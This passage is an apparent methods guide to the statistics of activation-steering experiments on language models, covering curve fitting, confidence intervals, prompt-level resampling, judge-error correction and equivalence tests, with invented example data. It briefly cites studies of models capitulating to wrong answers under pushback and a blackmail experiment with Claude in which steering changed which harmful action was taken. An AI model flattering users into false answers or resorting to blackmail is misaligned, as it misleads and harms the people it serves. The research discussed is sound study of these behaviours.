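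Subtracting the random directions' average effect before fitting assumes that the effects of the disturbance and the feature add up. Suppose the random directions produce apologies in 5% of outputs at low doses and 15% at dose 16. Subtracting the extra ten points ignores the overlap, since the disturbance and the feature could each cause an apology in the same output, which is counted only once. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, which used at least five random directions per experiment, fitted the uncorrected responses and used the random directions to set the validity ceiling. It also tried subtraction as a check. The conclusions stayed the same in five of eight comparisons, and one estimated difference between two midpoints grew from −5.5 to −8.3. Plotting the random directions' curve beside the feature's curve avoids the assumption and lets readers compare the two.

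The analysis also has to apply the control. The same study's plan required each steering vector to beat the random directions to be included in the results, but the code never applied this condition. Applying it afterwards would have removed one of the eight experiments.

### Fitting the four-parameter logistic

The main experiment on the apology direction gives these invented counts:

| Dose | Apologies in 200 outputs | Rate | Standard deviation from chance |
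|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5% | 1.5 points |
| 1 | 21 | 10.5% | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 46 | 23% | 3.0 points |
| 4 | 100 | 50% | 3.5 points |
| 8 | 154 | 77% | 3.0 points |
| 16 | 179 | 89.5% | 2.2 points |

The four-parameter logistic describes the expected rate p at dose x as

p = c + (d − c) / (1 + (e/x)ⁿ)

where c is the lower plateau, d the upper plateau, e the midpoint and n the Hill slope. At dose zero, p equals c.

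Fitting means choosing the four values that make the observed counts most probable. If k of N outputs show the behaviour at some dose, that dose contributes

k ln p + (N − k) ln(1 − p)

to the binomial log-likelihood, apart from a constant. The best fit maximises the sum over all doses. Ordinary least squares would be a poor choice here because it treats every miss of the same size alike. A curve that misses by 5 points is more than three standard deviations off at dose 0, but only 1.4 at dose 4.

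For the apology data, the best fit has plateaus of 5.0% and 94.8%, a midpoint of 3.99 and a slope of 2.00. The counts are rounded values from a curve with plateaus of 5% and 95%, a midpoint of 4 and a slope of 2, so the fit recovers that curve almost exactly. Real counts would scatter more, and the estimates would need confidence intervals.

Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, describe drc, a free package that fits this curve and many others. *Using R in Regulatory Toxicology* gives an example with binomial data on kidney inflammation. Adapted to the apology data, the command is

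`drm(count/total ~ dose, weights = total, type = "binomial", fct = LL.4())`

The package gives rising curves a negative slope, so it would report −2 here.

The binomial likelihood weights each dose by how much information it provides. Weights based on estimated standard deviations can be badly wrong. In one experiment in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, only 2 of 200 outputs were coherent at the highest dose. The standard deviation there was undefined, so the program substituted the smallest value it allowed, which gave the least certain point the greatest weight. The response had risen almost to its maximum by dose 30 and collapsed at dose 43. The fitted curve sloped downward, with a midpoint at 37, and the study excluded the result from its conclusions.

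The binomial likelihood also assumes independent outputs. At a single dose, one output from each of 200 randomly chosen prompts meets this condition, but ten outputs from each of 20 prompts do not, because outputs from the same prompt tend to be similar. Laboratories have the same problem with repeated measurements on one plate. The Assay Guidance Manual's *Assay Operations for SAR Support*, a guide for drug-discovery laboratories, advises averaging them into a single point before fitting. Another remedy is a quasi-binomial model, which estimates from the data how much the counts vary beyond binomial chance. The paper on the R package *BioRssay* lists this option as an advantage over drc.

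### What the highest doses contribute

If the researcher had stopped at dose 4, there would be four doses and four parameters, so the curve could pass through every point exactly and no data would be left to test the fit. That curve would have a midpoint of 4.3 and an upper plateau of 102%, which is impossible for a rate. With one fewer apology at dose 1, the midpoint would be 3.6 and the plateau 87%.

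Very different curves fit the data from the first four doses almost equally well. The table compares two of them, with upper plateaus fixed at 70% and 100%.

| Dose | Observed | Plateau at 70% | Plateau at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 46 | 48 | 46 |
| 4 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 8 | 154 | 129 | 157 |
| 16 | 179 | 138 | 187 |

The two curves have midpoints of 2.9 and 4.2. Up to dose 4, every count is within two apologies of both curves, a difference well within chance. At dose 8, the count is 25 above the first curve's prediction, which rules that curve out. At dose 16, the count is eight below the second curve's prediction, which suggests that the second curve's plateau is too high.

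When data do not reach a plateau, the Assay Guidance Manual allows researchers to fix the plateau at a known value. In one of its examples, fixing the lower plateau cut the midpoint's fitting error from 80% to 21% and more than doubled the estimated midpoint. This works for receptor binding because theory puts the plateaus at 0% and 100%. No such theory exists for steering, where the upper plateau depends on the direction and the prompts, so fixing it at 100% would hide the uncertainty shown in the table. If the estimated midpoint lies outside the tested range, the Manual recommends reporting only that it is below the lowest dose or above the highest.

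More doses do not help if the curve has no clear S-shape. *Decoding cell signaling via optimal transport and information theory* (2026) fitted Hill curves to the responses of cells at 13 doses of TNF, a signalling protein. Most of the curves had a well-defined midpoint. But the responses of cells lacking the gene A20, measured after four hours, showed no clear S-shape in the tested range, and the fitted midpoint was far too low. Fitting programs usually return a midpoint even when the data don't contain one, so the researcher has to look at the plot.

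### Relative and absolute midpoints

The midpoint e is a relative midpoint, the dose at which the response is halfway between the fitted plateaus. An absolute midpoint is the dose that gives a response of 50%. For the apology direction, both are 4, but only because the plateaus are equally far from 50%.

If the upper plateau were 65%, the relative midpoint would still be 4, where the rate would be 35%, but the absolute midpoint would be 6.9. If the upper plateau were 45%, no dose would make half of the outputs contain an apology, so the absolute midpoint would not exist.

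Ritz and colleagues consider absolute doses more relevant for binomial responses, while the Assay Guidance Manual recommends the relative midpoint for most laboratory tests. The absolute midpoint is the amount of steering at which the model is as likely to apologise as not, which is useful to someone who wants to control the model. The relative midpoint describes where along the dose axis a feature acts, regardless of how large its effect becomes. Calling either midpoint "the EC50" without specifying which one often causes confusion.

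An absolute midpoint also requires a meaningful definition of a 100% response. A rate has one by definition, but a rating or a log-odds needs a reference response to serve as 100%, and Sebaugh requires that reference to be stable and accurately measured. Sebaugh also requires at least two doses with predicted responses below 50% and at least two with predicted responses above it. The full apology grid meets this condition, unlike the grid that stops at dose 4.

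### Checking the fit and comparing shapes

A residual is the difference between the observed count and the count the curve predicts, divided by the standard deviation expected from chance, √(Np(1 − p)). This division puts all doses on the same scale. If the fit is good, most residuals lie between −2 and 2 and show no pattern.

The table compares the four-parameter fit with a simpler curve, a logistic function of the dose itself that runs from 0% to 100%. The last column gives the simpler curve's residuals.

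| Dose | Observed | Four-parameter fit | Logistic in dose | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.1 | 26.4 | −3.4 |
| 1 | 21 | 20.8 | 35.0 | −2.6 |
| 2 | 46 | 46.2 | 45.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 100 | 100.1 | 72.8 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 154 | 153.8 | 136.6 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 179 | 179.1 | 193.7 | −5.9 |

The simpler curve is too high at both ends and too low in the middle. This pattern means the curve has the wrong shape, whereas large residuals with random signs would suggest correlated outputs.

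The Akaike information criterion (AIC) measures fit with a penalty for complexity. It equals twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower is better. The four-parameter fit's AIC is 63 lower than that of the logistic in dose, mostly because its plateaus are free. If the logistic's plateaus are also free to vary between 0% and 100%, the difference shrinks to about 8, and the logistic's largest residual is about −2, at dose 8. With noisier data or fewer prompts, the two shapes would be hard to tell apart.

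In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, the four-parameter logistic had the best AIC in only one of five experiments. The study estimated how far the curve's midpoint moved between two settings. The size of this shift varied by up to a factor of three across five S-shaped functions, but its sign never changed. The estimated direction of a shift can therefore be reliable even when its estimated size is not.

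Ritz and colleagues recommend either fitting one curve chosen from established knowledge or averaging over several plausible ones. They acknowledge that most researchers instead fit several curves and keep the best, which makes the chosen curve look more certain than it is. Averaging over curves suits steering better, because little is yet established about which shape to expect.

Bretz and colleagues proposed MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedures and modelling) for drug trials in 2005. Before seeing the data, researchers list plausible shapes for the dose-response curve. They then test each shape for evidence of a dose effect, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. They fit only the shapes that pass, and use the fits to estimate the dose they need.

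Each test uses a contrast, a weighted sum of the observed responses whose weights follow the candidate shape and add up to zero. Suppose a behaviour appears in 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% of outputs at doses 0, 4, 8 and 16, with 50 prompts at each dose. For a steady rise, the weights are −7, −3, 1 and 9, which are the doses minus their average. The weighted sum is −0.6, or −0.8 standard errors, so this test detects no effect. For a rise and fall, the weights are −1, 1, 1 and −1, and the sum is 0.6, or 4.9 standard errors. The threshold for two tests is about 2.2 standard errors. Steering curves often reverse, so a researcher who tests only for a steady rise could miss a strong effect. The candidate shapes should include at least one that turns down.

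### Curves for individual prompts

The fits above describe a whole set of prompts. A mixed-effects model also describes how individual prompts differ. In the simplest nonlinear version, every prompt has a four-parameter curve with the same plateaus and slope but its own midpoint eᵢ:

ln eᵢ = μ + uᵢ

Here μ is the average log midpoint, and uᵢ is prompt i's deviation from it, drawn from a normal distribution whose spread is estimated from the data. The uᵢ terms account for the correlation between counts at different doses. The counts are correlated because every dose uses the same 200 prompts, and a prompt that produces an apology at dose 2 will probably produce one at dose 4.

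Pharmacologists use mixed-effects models because one patient often provides too few measurements to fit a separate curve, so the model also uses data from the other patients. Prompts are easier to study than patients, since a researcher can run each one at every dose without waiting for the last dose to wear off. Sampling 32 outputs for each of 200 prompts at six doses would require 38,400 outputs and give a rough curve for every prompt. A mixed-effects model can estimate how much the curves vary between prompts from far fewer outputs.

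The model also distinguishes the typical prompt's curve from the population average. Ritz and colleagues point to medrc, a companion package for continuous responses that estimates effective doses for both. These doses can differ greatly. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that each prompt has a Hill slope of 4 and the log midpoints have a standard deviation of 1. If the median midpoint is 4, the typical prompt reaches 90% of its maximal effect at a dose of 6.9, but the population average reaches 90% of its own maximum only at about 16.

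Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, used a linear mixed-effects model. They had Qwen2.5-14B support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and took the direction along which its activations varied most. They then steered along this direction while the model judged whether 175 news headlines were positive or negative. For headline i at dose αⱼ, their model is

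yᵢⱼ = β₀ + uᵢ + βαⱼ + error

where y is the expected judgement on a scale from 0 to 1, computed from the output probabilities. The random intercept uᵢ allows some headlines to be more positive than others before any steering, so these differences don't obscure the effect of the dose.

The slope β was 0.73 when the model chose between two labels and 0.84 when it gave a rating. Steering along a direction found from opinions therefore shifted judgements of sentiment too, and the seven other models tested gave similar results. However, these slopes can't be changes in y per unit of α if y and α are defined as in the paper. The paper used 11 doses between −1 and 1. If these were evenly spaced, the fitted slope would be only 0.68 even if y jumped from 0 to 1 at the middle dose. The published slopes presumably come from rescaled variables.

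Two choices limit what this analysis can show. The model fits a separate intercept for each headline but one slope for all of them, so it cannot detect headlines that respond weakly or in the wrong direction. Tan and colleagues found many such cases in their steering experiments, so adding a random slope would be useful. Lu and colleagues also limited the doses to the range where the average response to the opinion statements always moved in the same direction. This makes a straight line more reasonable but excludes reversals in that task. The headlines are a fairer test because they were not used to set the range.

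The same study shows how to handle more than two outcomes. The model had to explain whether claims about alphabetical order, such as "ice" coming before "house", were right, and another model classified the explanations. A multinomial mixed-effects model estimated how steering changed the odds of each kind of error relative to sound reasoning. One unit of steering toward the wrong answer multiplied the odds of a logical argument from false facts by about 11. A similar statistical model would suit the blackmail experiment with Claude, where stronger steering replaced one harmful action with another.

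### Finding a dose by bisection

Sometimes a researcher needs only the dose that produces a chosen response. Doctors often find a patient's dose by titration, adjusting it in steps according to the effect. A researcher can do this systematically by bisection, starting with one dose that is too low and one that is too high, testing the dose halfway between them, and repeating with the half of the range that must contain the target.

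Suppose the researcher wants apologies in 30% of outputs and knows that dose 0 is too low and dose 16 too high. Testing doses 8, 4, 2, 3 and 2.5 in turn gives rates of 77%, 50%, 23%, 37% and 30%, so the fifth test reaches the target.

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, used this method to set a language model's attitude to risk. They offered Llama-3.3-70B a choice between a guaranteed 50 tokens and an even chance of winning n tokens or nothing. The switching point is the value of n at which the model takes the gamble half the time, so it is an absolute midpoint with the reward as the dose. Without steering, it was about 125 tokens, although the gamble is worth more on average than the guaranteed 50 once n exceeds 100.

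Changing the prompt gave little control over the model's switching point. Describing the simulated person as "barely" risk-taking had no effect, while "slightly" made the model gamble for as little as 20 to 25 tokens. The team therefore steered along a probe's direction. They tried a coarse grid of steering strengths to find a promising range, then bisected that range until the switching point was close enough to a target. For targets from about 30 to 200 tokens, the average error was about 2 tokens.

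The true error may be somewhat larger than this. The search stops when the measured switching point is close to the target, so it favours strengths whose measured switching points were close partly by luck. The team fixed the random seeds and stored the results of each run. Testing the chosen strengths on fresh samples would give a fairer estimate.

Chance can also send the search in the wrong direction. With 40 outputs per test, a true rate of 37% at dose 3 would be measured as less than 30% about one time in eight. The search would then test only doses between 3 and 4 and miss the correct dose of about 2.5. It can recover from such an error if it fits a curve to all the results so far instead of relying on the latest comparison.

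Bisection also works only if the response keeps rising with dose and the target is below the plateau. When Fan and colleagues steered the model toward more creative uses for a brick, they aimed for a creativity score of 9 but reached only about 8.2. A search for one dose cannot show whether they missed the target because the response had plateaued or because it had begun to fall. A researcher has to test doses on both sides of the best one to tell which.

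## Confidence intervals and confidence bands

The fit to the apology data gave a midpoint of 3.99, but another set of 200 prompts would have given a somewhat different value. Papers report this uncertainty in four ways, and a shaded region or error bars on a plot can represent any of them.

An error bar describes the data at one dose. At dose 4 of the apology data, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, so the 95% error bar extends 7 percentage points on either side of 50%. A parameter interval describes a single number taken from the whole curve, such as 3.4 to 4.9 for the midpoint. A pointwise band describes the fitted curve at one dose at a time. At dose 4 it extends only 5 percentage points on either side, because data from the other doses help locate the curve there. A simultaneous band is wider, since it has to contain the entire true curve. In each case, 95% is the share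 of repeated experiments in which the interval or band would contain the true value or curve.

### Intervals for the midpoint

The quickest method is the delta method. The fitting program measures how sharply the log-likelihood falls on either side of the best fit and converts this into a standard error for each parameter. The standard error of a quantity calculated from a parameter is then roughly the parameter's standard error times the slope of the calculation. For the apology data, the logarithm of the midpoint has a standard error of 0.089, so the standard error of the midpoint is 3.99 × 0.089 = 0.35. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

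A 95% Wald interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, treats the log-likelihood as a parabola and ignores any limits on the parameter. For example, if the upper plateau is estimated at 95% with a standard error of 4 points, the interval runs from 87% to 103%, even though the plateau cannot exceed 100%.

Profile likelihood uses the log-likelihood itself instead of approximating it with a parabola. The researcher fixes the midpoint at each of a range of values, refits the other three parameters and records the log-likelihood. The 95% interval contains every midpoint for which twice the drop in log-likelihood from the best fit is at most 3.84, the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The table compares the methods on the full apology data and on the same data without doses 8 and 16.

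| Method | Doses up to 16 | Doses up to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method, on the dose | 3.3 to 4.7 | −6.7 to 15.4 |
| Delta method, on the log dose | 3.4 to 4.7 | 0.3 to 56 |
| Profile likelihood | 3.4 to 4.9 | 2.0 upward, no upper limit |
| Profile likelihood, plateau at most 100% | 3.4 to 4.8 | 2.0 to 5.0 |

With the full data, the choice of method hardly matters. Without the two highest doses, the delta method gives two very different intervals, one of which includes impossible negative midpoints. The profile-likelihood interval has no upper limit because a curve that never levels off fits the first four doses well. The formula 4.8% + 6.5% × x^1.4 predicts 9.6, 22.7, 44.0 and 100.4 apologies, against observed counts of 10, 21, 46 and 100. This curve is the limit of a Hill curve as its plateau and midpoint both go to infinity, and twice its drop in log-likelihood from the best fit is only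 about 0.3.

Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, call a parameter practically non-identifiable when its confidence interval is infinite but more data would make it finite. They warn that intervals based on the curvature at the best fit can be finite even then, and so hide the problem.

Limiting the plateau to 100% gives the midpoint an upper limit of 5.0, but that limit comes from the constraint as much as from the data. Testing higher doses is better, if the output is still coherent there. If it isn't, the researcher should report only that the midpoint is above 2.0. *Sterol divergence across eukaryotic kingdoms determines membrane susceptibility to saponins*, a laboratory study, reports testing higher doses because some curves had not reached a plateau and the first midpoints were therefore probably too low.

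### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

In a bootstrap, the researcher draws a new data set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, and refits the curve. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted midpoints form the interval. The researcher can include every step of the analysis by repeating it on each new data set. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* at first used fixed weights for the doses in its 10,000 resamples. Recalculating the weights for each resample changed its intervals only slightly.

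The bootstrap fails when every output at a dose has the same result. *Genesis Steering* reports that one vector made a Llama model refuse all 100 test prompts at the highest dose, with a standard error of 0.000. Resampling 100 refusals always gives 100 refusals, so a bootstrap would also show no uncertainty. An exact binomial interval for 100 out of 100 runs from 96% to 100%. The bootstrap also has trouble when the data show no plateau, because some resamples have no finite midpoint. If the program drops those fits, the interval will be much too narrow.

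Ren and Xia (2019), in *An algorithm for computing profile likelihood based pointwise confidence intervals*, compared the delta method, the bootstrap and profile likelihood on simulated drug trials. Each trial had five doses and a yes-or-no response, and the true curve was logistic in the dose. All three methods worked well near the upper plateau. Around and below the midpoint, intervals from the delta method and the bootstrap usually contained the true response in fewer than 95% of trials, while profile likelihood came closer to 95%, even with 20 patients per dose. However, profile likelihood requires repeated refitting, which sometimes fails to converge.

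A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible values for each parameter, and updates it with the data. The resulting distribution, the posterior, stays wide where the data contain little information. *BiDRA* (Labelle, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with ordinary least squares on about 421,000 drug-response curves. In one of the three data sets, least squares put the midpoint inside the tested range for 76% of curves, although only 39% were complete by the paper's rough criterion.

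In one case, two repeats of an experiment gave nearly identical responses, yet least squares estimated the response at high dose as 42% for one and −18% for the other. The Bayesian intervals for both were wide, so they gave no reason to think the repeats disagreed. But when the data don't show a plateau, the posterior depends heavily on the prior. A researcher should repeat the analysis with a different prior and report how far the upper limit moves.

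### Bands for the whole curve

A pointwise 95% band is valid for a single dose that the researcher chose in advance. It is too narrow for claims about the whole curve, such as that the response never exceeds 60%, or about a dose chosen after seeing the plot. If six 95% error bars were independent, all six would contain their true values only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74).

A simultaneous band replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier. For a curve with four parameters, 3.08 is a safe choice, and it widens the band at dose 4 of the apology data from 5 points on either side to 8. A band this wide is usually wider than necessary, especially if the researcher needs it only over a limited range. *Construction of Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Multiple Logistic Regression Models* (2016) obtained a multiplier of 2.206 for a two-parameter logistic curve over a range of low doses.

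The bootstrap can find a suitable multiplier for any curve. For each resample, the researcher refits the curve, measures how far it lies from the original at many closely spaced doses, divides each distance by the standard error at that dose and keeps the largest result. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the multiplier. *Learning the Average Dose-Response Function with a Right-Censored Treatment* (2026) uses a faster variant that gives observations random weights instead of refitting the curve.

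### Resample prompts, not outputs

The standard error of 0.035 is too small if the 200 outputs came from 20 prompts with 10 outputs each. How much too small depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. With m outputs per prompt, the variance of the rate is larger than under independence by a factor called the design effect:

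design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. Dividing 200 by 5.5 gives an effective sample size of about 36, and the standard error is 0.083, more than twice the original figure. The table shows other designs with the same correlation and a rate of 50%.

| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Total outputs | Effective sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 3.5 points |
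| 40 | 5 | 200 | 67 | 6.1 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 36 | 8.3 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 40 | 7.9 points |

Ten times as many outputs from the same 20 prompts hardly help, while spreading 200 outputs over 200 prompts more than halves the error.

A bootstrap should therefore resample prompts rather than individual outputs. With 20 prompts, each resample consists of 20 prompts drawn with replacement, and includes all of each drawn prompt's outputs at every dose. This also preserves the correlation between doses. Twenty prompts are still too few for a reliable interval. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for standard errors that allow for clustering. It also reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to have a 5% false-positive rate have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

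Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the correlation by having 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. On about 80% of the problems, a model's five attempts either all passed or all failed, and the median correlation among the 14 models in the main analysis was 0.74. Intervals that treated all attempts as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for describing performance on those 99 problems alone. In the apology example, the standard error for the 20 prompts alone would be 2.5 points. An author therefore has to state whether a result concerns the tested prompts or prompts of that kind in general. Claims about reliance usually concern prompts of that kind in general.

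Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that accounting for related questions made standard errors up to three times as large on a popular reading test. Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a prompt that showed the behaviour 60% of the time may always show it, and one that showed it 40% of the time may never show it. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance between questions, which sampling more answers per question cannot reduce.

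### Capitulation in eight models

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) resampled questions in this way. They asked eight Qwen and Llama models factual questions, objected to the answers and counted "flips", where a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The candidate direction was the difference in mean activations between flips and cases where the model kept its answer, calculated within questions that had produced both.

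Before any ablation, each direction had to pass a test on questions that weren't used to estimate it. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen flip projects further along the direction than a randomly chosen hold, where 0.5 is chance. A direction passed if it scored at least 0.70 and exceeded a threshold computed from shuffled labels. No direction passed in models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. The team then removed the direction at every layer in three models and measured the change in flips, computing confidence intervals by resampling the questions 2,000 times.

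| Model | Score | Questions | Flips before | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.632 (rejected) | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.778 | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.710 | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |

The rejected direction served as a negative control. If removing it had clearly changed the flip rate, ablation itself might have been disturbing the models. But the control was in a different model from the positive result, so it cannot rule out that ablation disturbed the larger Qwen in some general way. Removing random directions from that model would have been a more direct test.

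Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's score predicts whether removing it matters. Three models are little evidence for such a rule. The two Qwen results differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.7, so they are compatible with each other. The reduction in the larger Qwen is better supported than the rule, because its interval excludes zero even when whole questions are resampled.

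### Judge errors

These intervals account for the choice of questions but not for grading mistakes. In the same study, an author's labels agreed with the judge model's on 81% of 200 sampled responses, all from two of the smallest models. Running a model in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic also changed 10% to 12% of the verdicts.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct a judged rate p using a sample that people have also labelled. If the judge recognises a share q₁ of true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects a share q₀ of the others (its specificity), the corrected rate is

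(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose human labels on 100 outputs with an apology and 100 without show that the judge has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 97%. At dose 4, correcting for the judge's errors leaves the rate at about 50% and raises its standard error from 3.5 to 4.1 points. At dose 0, the correction lowers the rate from 5% to 2.2% and raises its standard error from 1.5 to 2.4 points. More than half of the apologies the judge detects at dose 0 are false alarms, so even a good judge can be a large source of error when a behaviour is rare.

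The correction can make a comparison worse if the judge's accuracy differs between conditions. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a judge that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on a Qwen model's answers but only 0.09 on a Gemma model's. In one comparison, using a single correction for both models reversed the sign of the estimated difference between them, and the interval excluded zero. Steering may cause the same problem, since text at dose 16 can look quite different from text at dose 0, so the labelled sample should include outputs from several doses. Fiedler resamples the labelled and test items separately so that the interval reflects sampling error from both.

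Repeated ratings from the same judge model add little information. On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by one model contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Adding a second judge model is more useful, because a separate curve for each judge shows how much the result depends on the choice of judge.

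### Direction, layer, dose and curve

A steering direction is an estimate from a limited set of texts. To include this uncertainty, a researcher can resample the texts, extract a new direction from each resample and repeat the steering experiment. Testing twenty directions at six doses on 50 prompts would take 6,000 outputs. Suppose the log midpoints of the new directions have a standard deviation of 0.15 after sampling noise is removed. The combined standard error is then √(0.15² + 0.089²) = 0.17, where 0.089 is the original standard error, and the interval for the apology midpoint widens from 3.4–4.7 to 2.8–5.6.

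Comparing the angles between directions takes less compute than steering runs but cannot replace them. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added an equally long vector at a right angle to each steering vector, which turned it by 45 degrees. In every case, this changed the model's logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one did. Directions 45 degrees apart can therefore have fairly similar effects.

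Choosing the best layer or dose biases the result upward. If the true rate is 50% at each of six layers and each measurement has a standard error of 3.5 points, the highest of the six measured rates will average about 54.5%. The simplest remedy is to choose the layer and dose on half of the prompts and measure the effect on the other half. Repeating the choice within each bootstrap resample shows how unstable the choice is, but the interval may still centre on an inflated estimate.

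Testing the best of many candidates requires a stricter threshold than testing one chosen in advance. Aamir and Bin Adil scanned 784 attention heads in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for one that distinguished flips from holds. They shuffled the labels 200 times and recorded the highest score of any head each time. The 95th percentile of these maxima was 0.821, and the best head's score with the real labels, 0.840, was only just above it. The multiplier for a simultaneous band is also based on the distribution of a maximum.

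To account for uncertainty about the curve's shape, the researcher can fit several plausible curves to each resample and average them, giving more weight to those with a better AIC. The average still depends on which shapes the researcher includes. The shapes diverge most beyond the highest tested dose, where there are no data to choose between them.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

A non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent, because any effect can be non-significant if the experiment is small enough. Aamir and Bin Adil write that removing the rejected direction "moves nothing", but the confidence interval for the effect runs from −5.9 to +2.1 points, so the true effect could be as large as the 4.8-point reduction in the larger Qwen model.

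An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin Δ, the smallest effect that would matter, and then tries to reject two hypotheses about the true effect δ:

δ ≤ −Δ and δ ≥ +Δ

If one-sided tests at the 5% level reject both an effect of −Δ or below and an effect of +Δ or above, the effect is smaller than the margin Δ in both directions. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

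Converting the capitulation study's published intervals with a normal approximation gives 90% intervals of −5.5 to +1.3 points for the small Qwen model and −1.5 to +4.3 points for Llama. With a margin of 5 points, only the effect in Llama counts as negligible. With a margin of 3 points, neither effect does.

Because the result depends so much on the margin, researchers should set it before seeing the data. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) tested whether better-quality text also improved the accuracy of a question-answering system. The quality score had risen by 0.18 on a scale with a range of 4, and an equal proportional gain in accuracy would have been 0.18/4 = 0.045, so the study preregistered that value as its margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points, because the differences of interest were 30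 to 48 points, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points.

Researchers who did not set a margin can still report the smallest one the data would satisfy. For the small Qwen model, this is 5.5 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such a figure an exclusion bound. It shows which effects the data rule out, but not that the remaining effects are too small to matter.

Equivalence tests need large samples. Suppose a behaviour occurs 10% of the time both with and without ablation, and the equivalence margin is 5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of passing the test, a study needs about 620 independent prompts in each condition, or fewer if both conditions use the same prompts and each prompt tends to give similar results in both.

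We can show that a feature has a negligible effect over a range of doses only if the 90% interval lies within the margin at every dose. A pointwise band is enough because the claim must pass at every dose, so adding doses makes it harder to establish. The range should include removal of the feature, in case the response is saturated.

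## Comparing curves between contexts

A researcher may calibrate a steering vector on ordinary chat prompts and then use it in an agent, a model that calls tools over several turns. In the new context, the response curve may shift left or right or reach a different height, and a measurement at one dose can't distinguish between these changes. Pharmacologists face the same problem when they compare a new batch of a drug with a standard, or measure one drug in the presence of another.

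### Relative potency and parallel curves

Relative potency is the ratio of the doses that produce the same effect. Suppose a direction's effect rises from 0% to 100% along a Hill curve with n = 2 in both contexts, with a midpoint of 4 in chat and 8 in the agent. The agent then needs twice the dose for every effect, so the relative potency is 0.5 throughout. The ratio of the effects at a given dose keeps changing:

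| Dose | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | Agent effect / chat effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 6% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 50% | 20% | 0.40 |
| 8 | 80% | 50% | 0.63 |
| 16 | 94% | 80% | 0.85 |
| 64 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 0.99 |

The same twofold shift reduces steering's effect in the agent by 71% at dose 2 and by 15% at dose 16, so researchers who tested only one of these doses would report very different losses depending on which they chose.

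A single figure for relative potency makes sense only if the curves are parallel, with the same plateaus and the same slope on a logarithmic dose axis. Suppose the agent's curve had a midpoint of 8 but a slope of 1. Reaching 10% of the maximum would take a dose of 1.3 in chat and 0.9 in the agent, while reaching 90% would take 12 and 72. The relative potency would be 1.5 at the 10% level, 0.5 at the midpoint and 0.17 at the 90% level. *Relative potency in nonsimilar dose–response curves* (Ritz, Cedergreen and colleagues, 2006) therefore treats relative potency as a function of the response level when curves differ in shape or limits. The paper is about herbicides, where the 90% level matters for killing weeds and the 10% level for sparing the crop.

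If the plateaus differ as well, the researcher has to compare either doses that give the same response or doses that give the same fraction of each curve's range. *Relative Potency Functions for Dose-Response Studies* (Dinse and Umbach) says the choice depends on whether the difference in plateaus is a property of the chemicals or a result of how the data were collected.

Laboratories check that curves are parallel before they report a relative potency. When measurements are very precise, a significance test can reject curves over trivial differences in shape, so many laboratories now use equivalence tests instead. *Development of an In Vitro Test Method* describes a switch to an equivalence test that required the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the slopes to lie between 0.67 and 1.50. *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab* showed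 that two curves had equivalent slopes and plateaus before refitting both with shared values for them, so that only the midpoints could differ.

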